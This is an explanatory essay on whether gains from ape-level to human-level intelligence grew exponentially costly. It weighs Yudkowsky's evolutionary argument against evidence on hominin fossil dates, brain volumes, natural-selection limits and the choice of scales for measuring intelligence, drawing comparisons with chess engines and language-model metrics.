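# Is the Step from Ape-Level to Human-Level Intelligence Exponentially Hard? The Evolutionary Argument and the Returns on Intelligence

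## What it means for a step in intelligence to be exponentially hard

Human ancestors went from roughly ape-level intelligence to that of modern people in about seven million years, after animals with nervous systems had been evolving for more than five hundred million. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) take this short time as evidence that human-level intelligence may not be much harder to produce than ape-level intelligence, and that further gains may be easy too. Others answer that the step required other resources that the short time doesn't reflect, or that extra intelligence achieves only modestly more, however hard it is to produce. Much of the dispute is about whether the step was *exponentially hard*, meaning that each equal gain in intelligence requires a fixed multiple of the resources needed for the previous one.

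"Ape level" here means the general problem-solving ability of the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Nobody can test that animal, so researchers usually estimate its ability from living great apes.

The question goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought the explosion was beyond question, but his argument does not establish how large each improvement would be or how much work it would take. If each successor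 is sufficiently harder to design than the last, the improvements will slow down and stop.

Nearly fifty years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made that gap the central issue. Yudkowsky calls it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an agent gains by using its existing ability to build better minds. In the report's pessimistic case, improving a mind is like searching blindly through possible designs. A design with *n* yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ variants, so each further choice doubles the number of candidates to search. Exponentially growing investment would then produce only steady gains, and self-improvement would fizzle out. Yudkowsky rejects this view, partly because the evolution of human ancestors seems to show no such pattern.

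### Dates and brain volumes

Humans and chimpanzees both descend from an ape that lived in Africa, and both lines have been evolving ever since. Textbooks and popular accounts commonly put the split at around six or seven million years ago. *Parting ways* (D'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues, 2026) collected 202 molecular estimates and found a median of 6.5 million years, but pooling only the whole-genome studies gave 8.0 million, with a range of 7.3 to 8.7. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* gives 5.5 to 6.3 million. The round figure could therefore be off by a million years or more in either direction, which is a small error compared with half a billion years.

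For brain size, Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give averages from measured skulls:

| | Approximate dates | Average brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | living | 405 ml |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 ml |
| *Homo erectus* | from about 2 million years ago | 959 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* | from about 300,000 years ago | 1,330 ml (living people) |

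*Australopithecus* walked upright with a brain barely larger than a chimpanzee's, and most other species of the genus average between 420 and 510 ml. The *Homo erectus* figure covers only skulls from Java and China; the early African skulls, which Tattersall and colleagues class separately, average 825 ml. A living human's brain is about 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's, and writers who say "four times" are rounding up or starting from a smaller-brained ancestor. Ice Age *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,499 ml, well above people today, so the last column does not rank intelligence.

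### A formula for hardness

Suppose intelligence comes in equal levels, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $C(n)$ be the total input it takes to reach level *n*. Intelligence is exponentially hard if

$$C(n) = b^n, \quad b > 1.$$

The step from level *n* to the next then takes $b^{n+1} - b^n = (b-1)\,b^n$ units of resources, which is *b* times what the previous step took. Total resources *C* are enough to reach level $n = \log_b C$, and gaining one more level requires multiplying that total by *b*.

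How much harder it is to reach human level than ape level depends on *b* and on the number of levels between them. If ape level is *a* and human level is *h*, reaching human level takes $b^{h-a}$ times as much effort as reaching ape level. With *b* = 10 and a gap of one level, it takes ten times as much. With *b* = 1.01 and the same gap, it takes only one percent more, so a step can be exponentially hard by definition and still be easy in practice. Effort can also rise without rising exponentially. If $C(n) = n^2$, every step takes more effort than the last, but the step from 100 to 101 takes 201 units and the next takes 203, which is only slightly more.

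Strictly speaking, a single step can't be exponential, because rising curves of many shapes can pass through the same two points, ape and human. An argument about the curve's shape needs at least a third point, which is why *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* come up often in this debate.

### Cheap in one input, dear in another

The formula doesn't specify what the input is. Evolution's inputs were time, selection (the differences in reproduction through which genes for better brains spread), and brain tissue, which every animal has to grow and feed. Engineers use research effort, computing power and money.

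The step from ape to human can look small when measured in years but large when measured in brain tissue or energy. It added little more than one percent to the time that came before it. But it also added 925 ml to a chimpanzee-sized brain of 405 ml, more than twice the original volume, and the human brain now uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy.

Selection is harder to measure. Yudkowsky uses years as a stand-in for it, but he also thinks it very plausible that competition among human ancestors came to depend on brains more than it does in other animals. If so, a million years late in the record may contain far more selection for intelligence than a million years early on. An input that changes over time but that a count of years leaves out is called a *hidden variable*.

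Computer chess shows the same thing among machines. The gap between two players' Elo ratings determines the expected result of their games. Yudkowsky notes that an unchanged program needs exponentially more computing power to make roughly linear gains in Elo. This is exponential hardness, with computing power as the input. Yet Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. Deep Rybka 3 was thus rated some 500 points higher with about a fifth of the computing power. Ratings from different eras are only roughly comparable, but the direction is clear. The improvement came from better algorithms, which a list of hardware costs would not show.

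### Cost and payoff

The *cost of intelligence* is how much input a given gain in intelligence requires. The *payoff from intelligence* is how much more an agent or a society achieves because of that gain. Returns on intelligence investment depend on both, and we can't infer one from the other.

Suppose a software update that takes few resources makes a weather forecaster a far better reasoner. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in today's measurements grow exponentially over the forecast. With the same instruments, even a flawless reasoner could predict only somewhat further ahead, so the update would bring only a modest benefit. Ord (2026) makes the general point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an optimal reasoner would still face intractable prediction problems in chaotic domains.

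Large language models show the reverse. Developers train them to predict text, and *log-perplexity* measures the average error of those predictions, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published this figure for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 took years of research and a great deal of money, and although it looks small, it led to a model that could do original mathematics.

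Increasing intelligence can be worthwhile even if the required input grows exponentially. Suppose that each level multiplies the return by *p* and the required input by *b*. The return per unit of input at level *n* is $(p/b)^n$, which rises with *n* if *p* is larger than *b*. Yudkowsky's example is the chipmaker Intel, which put exponentially more money and researcher-hours into each generation of processors, while the chips' computing power grew even faster. If *p* is smaller than *b*, or if the return levels off, the pessimists are right about returns.

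### The measurement problem

All of this took for granted that the levels of intelligence stand at equal distances. Nobody knows how to space them.

Suppose five minds, in order of ability, take 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units of effort to produce. Effort grows exponentially with intelligence if we number the minds 1 to 5, but linearly if we number them 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Both scales put the minds in the same order. Without an independent reason to prefer one scale, whether a step is "exponentially hard" depends as much on the choice of scale as on the minds.

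Chess has this problem even though it has one of the best scales available. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of another measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. An extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly over time in Elo, so they have improved exponentially in odds, and Ord sees no clear answer as to which description is better. The choice of scale also affects how quickly returns on computing power seem to diminish. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points, progress is exponentially hard as measured by Elo. But the same doubling multiplies strength by about 1.4 on the odds scale, so strength there grows as the square root of computing power, and returns diminish much more mildly.

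There is no agreed definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky usually works with "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to hit narrow targets in many fields without wasting computation, and concedes that this does not correspond very directly to anything in the historical record. Ord cites a rival view from the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new abilities. By that definition, a machine that knows more because it trained on more data is not necessarily more intelligent.

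In practice people fall back on things they can count.

**Test batteries.** Comparative psychologists give several species the same tasks, such as finding hidden food or choosing the larger of two amounts, and add up the scores. This is the only one of these scales that includes both apes and humans. But the tasks have to be ones that apes can attempt, so they exclude algebra and writing, and adult humans score near the top of the range. A score of 60 against 40 shows which species did better, but not how much more intelligent it is. The tests also can't cover species known only from fossils.

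**Prediction error.** Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers. It is precise and can show changes of pace, but it can't be computed for apes. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. They found that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't show that intelligence grew seven times faster, because nobody knows how much ability a drop of 0.01 represents. The measure also misses what developers add after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among downloadable models with the same prediction error, scores on a broad index of abilities still rise about half as fast as they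 do at the downloadable frontier.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. Episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes. Ord objects that the horizon behaves like an engineer's mean time between failures, even though hours look like a proper scale with a real zero. The horizon approaches infinity as a system nears perfect reliability on the tasks in the set, which cover a fairly narrow range of work, though the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

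Economic output is another possible measure of intelligence. It can be counted in equal units of money, and it is close to what most people care about. But it measures what intelligence produces rather than intelligence itself, and it also depends on population, machinery and inherited knowledge. Yudkowsky observes that essentially constant human brains produced all the technological progress in recorded history. Output therefore rose enormously while intelligence barely changed.

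The choice of scale can change the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checked four measures of recent AI progress. Progress on three of them sped up around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The fourth, an index built from machine-learning puzzles with five attempts allowed and no outside tools, fit a single straight line.

The number of years between two fossil species and the difference in their brain volumes don't depend on how we score their intelligence. An argument can therefore compare these quantities from one species to the next without using scores. But it still requires some reason to think that the gap in ability between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* was about as large as the gap between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, and neither dates nor brain volumes can provide one.

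## The argument that human evolution shows no exponential cost

If each gain in intelligence had cost ten times as much as the one before, *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. In fact the two intervals were about equal. Yudkowsky rests much of his case against exponential cost on this comparison. He sketches it in section 3 of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defends it in section 3.6, and admits in a footnote that the short version is "incredibly oversimplified". Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

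1. Natural selection worked by much the same method throughout.
2. The intervals between successive ancestors did not lengthen tenfold.
3. The gains in ability over those intervals were large.
4. Therefore the cost of each gain did not rise exponentially.

The premise that evolution's method stayed the same is the safest. Mammals evolved through mutation, the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, and selection, and Yudkowsky points out that nothing as fundamental as the origin of sex altered that process. But a constant method doesn't guarantee constant selection for better brains, and evolutionary time can also be measured in generations. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, allows 25 years per generation for hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Six million years is then 240,000 generations.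 A small mammal that breeds every year gets six million generations in the same time, so the human step looks even shorter in generations than in years.

The intervals are easy to check. Van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, list the ages of the oldest known fossils of each species. They also estimate when each species really arose, since its earliest members probably left no fossils that anyone has found. Subtracting their dates gives these intervals, in millions of years:

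| Dates used | *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo erectus* | *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest known fossils | 1.89 | 1.61 |
| Estimate, if the chance of fossils forming varied between periods | 1.74 | 1.78 |
| Estimate, if it varied over each species' lifespan | 1.84 | 2.02 |

A tenfold rise would have made the later interval about 18 million years long. Yudkowsky's illustration gives 3.2 million years for the earlier interval and 1.8 million for the later one. That would put *Australopithecus* at least five million years ago, before any known fossil of the genus, so the figures look more like the ages of two fossils than the lengths of the intervals. If this is a mistake, it doesn't affect the argument, because equal intervals also fall far short of a tenfold rise.

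The premise about gains is the weak one, because the conclusion follows only if the two gains were also of comparable size.

### Five hundred million years, then six

A much longer baseline gives a more striking result. Suppose brains evolved for 500 million years before the human and chimpanzee lines split and for 6 million years afterwards. Suppose also that evolutionary effort was constant, so that years measure it, and that each level of intelligence costs ten times the last. Then $C(n) = 10^n$, counted in millions of years, and the gap between ape level *a* and human level *h* is

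$$h - a = \log_{10} 506 - \log_{10} 500 = \log_{10} 1.012 \approx 0.005.$$

Humans would be only about 0.005 levels above apes. Gaining one whole level would have taken another 4.5 billion years, roughly the age of the Earth.

Nobody knows how much ability a level represents, but two consequences follow regardless. First, the six million years just before the split would have produced a gain of $\log_{10}(500/494)$, which is also about 0.005, so human ancestors would have improved no more in the six million years after the split than in the six million before it. Second, the chimpanzee line has had as much time since the split as the human line. With the same effort it should have gained just as much, and chimpanzees and people should now be equally intelligent.

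The gap remains small under different dates. If the split happened eight million years ago, the gap is 0.007 levels. If we count only the last fifty million years, roughly the time Yudkowsky allows for evolution from mouse-like ancestors to humans, it is still only about 0.05. The result depends more on the factor of ten. For humans to stand one full level above apes, the factor would have to be 1.012, making each level only 1.2 percent harder to reach than the last. The calculation is therefore a problem only for people who think the difficulty rises steeply.

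If the real gap between apes and humans is much larger than 0.005 levels, at least one of the assumptions is false. There are four to choose from:

- The cost of intelligence did not rise exponentially, or rose by only a tiny factor per level. This is Yudkowsky's answer.
- Some input rose. For humans to gain a full level at the tenfold rate, the last six million years would have had to contain 4,500 units of effort instead of 6, or 750 times the earlier rate. Stronger selection for intelligence is the obvious candidate.
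- The gap really is small on the relevant scale. Individual people may be only slightly more intelligent than apes, with language and inherited knowledge accounting for most of what they achieve.
- The step was luck. A cost in years is at best an average, and one lineage may have gained in six million years what would normally take billions.

These answers can be combined. A moderate rise in selection together with a moderate gap would be consistent with costs that rise quite steeply, though less than tenfold. The remaining debate is over how much weight each answer deserves. Evidence about selection and brain tissue bears on whether an input rose, and evidence about language and culture bears on the size of the gap. Luck has to be treated separately, because people could only find themselves on a planet where the step had succeeded.

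### Which fossils to compare

Yudkowsky raises the objection that his three fossil species may not mark equal steps in ability. On this objection, ability might have improved ten times as much between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* as between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*.

Suppose both intervals, from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, lasted 1.8 million years. If each level of intelligence takes ten times as long as the last, climbing *x* levels above *Australopithecus* takes $k(10^x - 1)$ million years, where *k* is a constant. Call the climb to *Homo erectus* one level. Then $9k = 1.8$, so $k = 0.2$. After the full 3.6 million years, $10^x = 19$ and *x* is about 1.28, so the later interval added 0.28 of a level. The dates therefore fit a tenfold rise in the time per level if the later gain was a little over a quarter of the earlier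 one. If the two gains were equal, the time per unit of ability stayed constant, and if the later gain was twice as large, it halved.

Brain volume, at least, did not grow in equal steps. Gingerich combined 14 earlier studies, covering 233 specimens, and found that volume stayed roughly flat from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, and then stayed flat until about 700,000 years ago, when a second rise began. Someone who compared fossils from 3.2, 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago would see almost no growth over a long interval and then a lot over a short one, and might conclude that gains were getting much easier. Fossils from 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago would suggest the opposite.

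*Homo erectus* is an especially awkward marker because the species lasted so long. Tattersall and colleagues give an average of 917 ml for skulls from Sangiran in Java, which are 1.0 to 1.3 million years old, and 1,148 ml for skulls from Ngandong, also in Java, which are only about 110,000 years old and so date from a time when *Homo sapiens* already existed. Using the oldest members of each species avoids this problem, but the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils are 200,000 to 300,000 years old, while Tattersall and colleagues date symbolic thinking to around 100,000 years ago and suspect that the invention of language set it off. If they are right, an important part of the gain came after the species appeared, and moving the endpoint 200,000 years later could change the gain a good deal while barely changing the interval.

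Yudkowsky answers the objection partly with evidence from human ancestors. He thinks their throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes suggest that progress was steady or somewhat accelerating, and certainly not slowing, though he describes this argument as hand-waving.

Later work on brain size supports him. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls a thousand times, varying the data and the family tree to allow for uncertainty in both. They found that brains grew relative to body size within species, faster in later species than in earlier ones, and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that an accelerating trend fitted the data best, though only slightly better than one of the alternatives.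 Tattersall and colleagues describe a different pattern, in which most of the growth came with the arrival of new species, but this isn't a slowdown either, at least until brains began to shrink after the Ice Age.

The record of tools and shelters also supports his argument, because it shows more progress late than early. Handaxes appeared between 1.78 and 1.6 million years ago, and Tattersall and colleagues see little conceptual advance for a long time afterwards. Throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters came during the time of *Homo heidelbergensis*, a larger-brained species that had appeared by about 600,000 years ago.

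So the reply puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the later gain was only a quarter of the earlier one. It doesn't measure either gain, though, because everything on the list is a proxy for intelligence. Tools are the least reliable proxy because, like economic output, they also depend on inherited knowledge. A group whose members are each only slightly cleverer than their grandparents might still invent things faster and faster, so the tool record could accelerate even while gains in individual intelligence were shrinking.

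### Why no other species caught up

Yudkowsky's other reply is that if evolution had faced steeply diminishing returns, humans would have close competitors. The leading species would slow down as further gains became harder, and the species behind it, for which gains were still easy, would nearly catch up. Complex grammar, for example, should have been far harder to evolve than protolanguage, which is speech in words with little or no grammar. Chimpanzees should therefore have reached protolanguage in the long time human ancestors needed for grammar, but they haven't. He contrasts human intelligence with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, but none has poisons so much better than its rivals' that it has taken over.

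A small calculation shows the effect he has in mind. Suppose one species starts with 3 units of past effort and another with 1, and each adds a unit every million years. If each level takes ten times as much effort as the last, the leader begins $\log_{10} 3$, or about 0.48, levels ahead. Nine million years later the totals are 12 and 10, and the lead has shrunk to 0.08 levels. If every level takes the same effort, the lead never shrinks. A species also cannot close the gap by copying another. Yudkowsky notes that poorer countries grow fast by importing technology, whereas the genetic improvements of hominins never reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

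But the calculation works only if evolution kept selecting for the same thing at the same rate in both species. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher quoted in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, argues that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so fairly simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at them. Ngo only partly agrees. He very roughly estimates a 45 percent chance that other animals lack advanced cultural skills, such as language and teaching, mainly because selection for those skills was weak. He gives 40 percent to the skills being of little use to an animal that isn't already clever and sociable, and 15 percent to their being too complex to acquire, which is the only one of these explanations that concerns cost.

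Humans also had close competitors until recently. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of the *Homo sapiens* who lived alongside them, and they survived until around 40,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues find that larger brains evolved independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, in eastern Asia, Europe and Africa. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, and that *Homo sapiens* then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals.

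This objection weakens the argument less than it might seem to. Neanderthals and modern humans shared most of their evolutionary history, including most of the growth from ape-sized brains, so they would have ended up close together whatever the costs were. To test the argument, we need a species that was further behind. The line in eastern Asia separated earlier, and on the few skulls available, its brain size fell further behind that of the African line. The Sangiran skulls, at 917 ml, are about 80 ml smaller than two African skulls from about a million years ago, which measure 995 ml each. The Ngandong skulls, at 1,148 ml, are about 300 ml smaller than an early *Homo sapiens* skull from Herto in Ethiopia, which measures about 1,450 ml and is about 160,000 years old. African skulls from around a million years ago vary so much that the size of the earlier gap is uncertain, but there is no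 sign of the eastern line catching up.

Another explanation for the missing rivals is that the first species to fill an ecological role, or niche, can keep others out. Mills and colleagues use this to argue that a trait can be unique without being hard to evolve. Their example is bacteria that live on light, which evolved at least twice, with two kinds of pigment suited to different conditions. Each kind seems to have prevented more of its own type from evolving. The evidence from hominins is mixed. Van Holstein and Foley find that new hominin species probably formed more slowly when many already existed, as we'd expect if niches were filling up. Within *Homo*, however, new species seem to have formed faster when more *Homo* species existed. Extinctions in *Homo* became more frequent as the number of species fell, perhaps because a single innovative species replaced several others at about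 the same time.

A full niche could explain why no second technological species has appeared since modern humans spread around the world, but not why none appeared earlier. Until hominins arrived in Australia and the Americas fairly recently, animals there had tens of millions of years without such a competitor. Lineweaver (2007) similarly argues in *Paleontological Tests* that if human-like intelligence were so useful, creatures on separate continents should have evolved it independently, but they did not.

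Lineweaver argues that evolution has no general tendency towards intelligence. Charts of relative brain size over the last 200 million years do show a rise, but mainly because people picked the trait in which humans are extreme and then traced it back through human ancestors. A chart of nose length along the line that leads to elephants would also show a steady rise, though most other animals' noses stayed much the same. Similarly, most lineages that branched off from the human line kept roughly the relative brain size they had at the time. Birds, dolphins, hoofed mammals and carnivores are exceptions, which he attributes to the genetic machinery that all these animals share. Even so, dolphins have had large brains for some 20 million years without developing technology.

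*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) cites evidence that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction, because large brains mean longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. A cleverer brain may therefore not have been worth having for many species, even if it was easy to evolve.

This greatly weakens the argument from missing rivals. Elephants have no close competitor in trunk length, but that doesn't show that longer trunks get easier to evolve. Diminishing returns would have let rivals catch up only if selection had kept favouring greater intelligence in them, and for most animals it evidently didn't.

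The same point undermines the use of 500 million years in the earlier calculation. If selection favoured intelligence for only a small part of that time, producing apes took much less effort than 500 million years of selection for intelligence. Suppose it took one percent of that, or 5 million years' worth, and that selection favoured intelligence throughout the 6 million years after the split. The gap between apes and humans is then $\log_{10}(11/5)$, or about 0.34 levels, even though each level still takes ten times as much effort as the last.

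## Selection pressure: whether evolution worked harder on the human brain

Humans would also be 0.34 levels above apes if selection favoured intelligence for the full 500 million years and became a hundred times stronger when the human and chimpanzee lines split. The 6 million years since the split would contain as much selection for intelligence as 600 million earlier years, and $\log_{10}(1100/500)$ is about 0.34. A thousandfold rise in selection strength gives $\log_{10}(6500/500)$, or about 1.1 levels, while a tenfold rise gives only 0.05. A full level would require the 750-fold rise calculated earlier.

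Yudkowsky takes the possibility of such a large rise seriously. He imagines that selection on brains was a thousand times stronger during the 1.8 million years since *Homo erectus*, so that the step to *Homo sapiens* would have taken about as much selection as all the brain evolution since multicellular life began.

### What sets the pace of evolution

The natural unit of time for selection is the generation, as Gingerich argued in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (2001). Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers $1+s$ surviving offspring for every one that other individuals leave. In a population of size *N*, two standard approximations describe what happens to it:

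$$P(\text{spreads to everyone}) \approx 2s, \qquad T \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s} \text{ generations.}$$

Most useful mutations disappear, because the first few carriers may die young or happen not to pass them on. Yudkowsky's example is a mutation with a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000. It has a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, and if it does so, it takes $2 \times 13.1/0.03$, or about 875 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years. Smaller advantages do much worse:

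| Advantage *s* | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed | How many could spread one after another in 6 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6% | 875 | 22,000 | 274 |
| 0.003 | 0.6% | 8,750 | 220,000 | 27 |
| 0.0003 | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million | 2 |

Population size has little effect on how long a mutation takes to spread. In a population of 10,000, the 3 percent mutation needs 614 generations instead of 875. But population size greatly affects how long the mutation takes to appear. Suppose a particular copying error occurs once in every 100 million copies of a gene. In a population of 10,000, with two copies per individual, it occurs about once in 5,000 generations. Only 6 percent of such mutations spread through the population, so the average wait for one that does is about 83,000 generations, or two million years. In a population of 500,000, the wait is 42,000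 years.

Counting years also leaves out a probable fall in the supply of new mutations. Apes breed more slowly than the small mammals they descend from and are much rarer. A population of 500,000 small mammals that breed every year produces 1,250 times as many new mutations per year as 10,000 apes with 25-year generations. Stronger selection on the brain counts as extra effort only if it more than makes up for this drop.

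### How far selection could rise

For one version of a gene to replace another, carriers of the old version must leave fewer offspring, and carriers of the new one must leave enough extra offspring to make up the difference. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane realised that a species' reproductive capacity therefore limits how fast such replacements can happen. In an example from a review essay in Inference, each individual leaves ten offspring, so a new mutation could reach 10 carriers in one generation and 100 in the next, but only if they replace a similar number of individuals without it.

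Haldane estimated in 1957 that a species could sustain about one replacement of a gene version by a better one every 300 generations, which would allow 800 in human evolution since the split from chimpanzees. That figure depends on how common the better version is at the start. *Substitution load revisited* explains that Haldane was thinking of versions that were already present in the population and became useful when the environment changed. These need fewer deaths to spread than a mutation that starts with a single carrier. A single death can also remove several inferior genes, so the same deaths can contribute to several replacements.

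Other writers measure the limit in bits, where one bit of selection cuts the possibilities in half. An earlier blog post by Yudkowsky, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives the example of two parents with 16 children, two of whom breed. Selection keeps one child in eight, which is three bits. He suggests roughly one bit per generation for mammals. Robert Worden's "A Speed Limit for Evolution" (1995) gives a stricter limit for any one part of an animal, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. At a tenth of a bit per generation, 240,000 generations could add 24,000 bits to the design of the brain, or about three kilobytes. If that were right, the step from ape to human would have required very little new design, regardless of how selection pressure on the brain changed.

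Later work challenged these limits. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a computer simulation contradicted Yudkowsky's calculated limit on the information in the human genome, and Worden's result must either be wrong or depend on extra assumptions. The physicist David MacKay argued that sexual reproduction, by shuffling genes, lets a population gain information much faster than Worden allowed. However, his model adds up the effects of separate genes, and the effects of real genes often depend on one another.

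Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved the most general result in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). When selection on each gene is weak, the old limits are too strict by a factor as large as the population size. Strong selection is wasteful because much of it only changes how quickly a gene spreads, not whether it does. In their example, an effective population of about 10,000 with modest differences in fitness could gain up to 600 bits per generation. Over 240,000 generations, that would come to 144 million bits, or 18 megabytes, which is thousands of times the figure from Worden's limit. They doubt that real populations get close to this, since some selection is strong and changing conditions can undo earlier gains. Still, their result means that limits on information can't show that the human step involved little selection.

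A different limit applies to how much selection on one trait can *increase*. According to Price's equation, a basic result in evolutionary theory, selection changes the average of an inherited trait in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = r\,\sigma_w\,\sigma_z,$$

where $\sigma_z$ is the spread of the trait, $\sigma_w$ is the spread of relative reproductive success, and *r* is the correlation between them. García-Pintos (2024), in *Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits*, derives limits of the same kind that also allow for mutation and chance. Reproductive capacity limits $\sigma_w$, and *r* can't exceed 1. If neither spread changes, a hundredfold rise in selection on intelligence requires the correlation to have been 0.01 or less beforehand, and a thousandfold rise requires it to have been 0.001 or less.

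Such low starting correlations are easy to imagine for scorpions, Yudkowsky's example of an animal that relies less on its brain to compete than humans do. Apes already depended heavily on their brains, but a low correlation is plausible even for them if the benefits of being cleverer were roughly offset by the extra food and slower growth that larger brains required. Selection would then have mostly kept brain size stable until that balance changed.

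Some improvements also have to come in order. If mutation B helps only individuals who already have mutation A, selection can't favour B much until A is common. Yudkowsky concludes that stronger selection can spread many independent improvements at once but speeds up the building of complicated new machinery much less. A hundred times as much selection therefore wouldn't have produced a hundred times as much new machinery. With a 3 percent advantage at each stage, at most 274 mutations could have spread one after another since the split, even if each appeared at the moment it was needed. He thinks this is why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, although selection on them probably became much stronger.

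### What genes and fossils record

Geneticist Bruce Lahn and colleagues measured how fast brain-related genes evolved by counting the DNA changes that altered the proteins those genes make and dividing by the time available, according to an article from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). The genes evolved much faster in humans and macaques than in mice and rats, and faster on the line leading to humans than on the line leading to macaques. Lahn concluded that selection for greater intelligence was far more intense in human evolution.

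A team from Chicago, Taiwan and Japan found the opposite. Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace* quotes team member Chung-I Wu as saying that the evolution of genes active in the human brain had slowed down. Wu thinks brain genes become harder to change as the brain becomes more complex, which would make further improvements harder to evolve. If a gene takes part in more processes, a change that improves one of them is more likely to damage another. But slow change in proteins doesn't rule out strong selection, since evolution can also alter when and where genes are active.

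Much of the search has since moved to the DNA that controls genes. UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025) reports on "human accelerated regions", stretches of DNA that changed about ten times faster than expected from other mammals. A team led by Yin Shen tested the regions' effects in neurons grown from human and chimpanzee cells and linked them to brain development. Scientists singled out these regions because they had changed fastest, so the tenfold rate is weak evidence about the brain as a whole. Even if selection on intelligence did rise tenfold, humans would gain only 0.05 levels in the calculation above.

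Hawks and colleagues claimed in 2007 that genetic change in humans had sped up about a hundredfold since the start of farming. The claim shocked Yudkowsky, who suspects that much of the change involved digesting milk and wheat or adapting skin colour to different latitudes. The speed-up also began only about 10,000 years ago. Even if all of the change had improved intelligence, 10,000 years at a hundred times the normal rate equals a million years of ordinary evolution. That would add less than a thousandth of a level if each level takes ten times as much evolution as the one before.

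Brain volumes give a rough idea of how strong the selection had to be. Gingerich measures the rate of evolution in *haldanes*, or standard deviations per generation. If the standard deviation of brain volume within a species is about 10 percent of the average, growth from 405 to 1,330 ml is about 12 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Spread over 240,000 generations, that is 0.00005 haldanes. If half of the variation in brain volume is inherited, the parents of each generation needed brains only 0.0001 standard deviations larger than average. For a 1,000 ml brain, that is about a hundredth of a millilitre.

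This average includes long pauses and perhaps some reversals, so selection could have been far stronger in bursts. It also covers only volume, and brains can improve without growing. But it shows that extremely weak selection, if steady, could have tripled the size of the brain. So the brain's growth alone is not evidence that selection was anywhere near its limits.

### Would small improvements have spread at all?

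Yudkowsky argues that even stronger selection can't save the claim that intelligence gets exponentially harder to improve. If it had become much harder to improve, each new mutation would have brought a smaller benefit. The formulas above show that mutations with small benefits spread slowly, and that most never spread. Steeply diminishing returns would therefore have nearly stopped evolution, and humans wouldn't have become much cleverer than chimpanzees. So he thinks that if we discovered that past selection was huge, we should believe that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is also huge, and that each gain in intelligence took about the same amount of selection.

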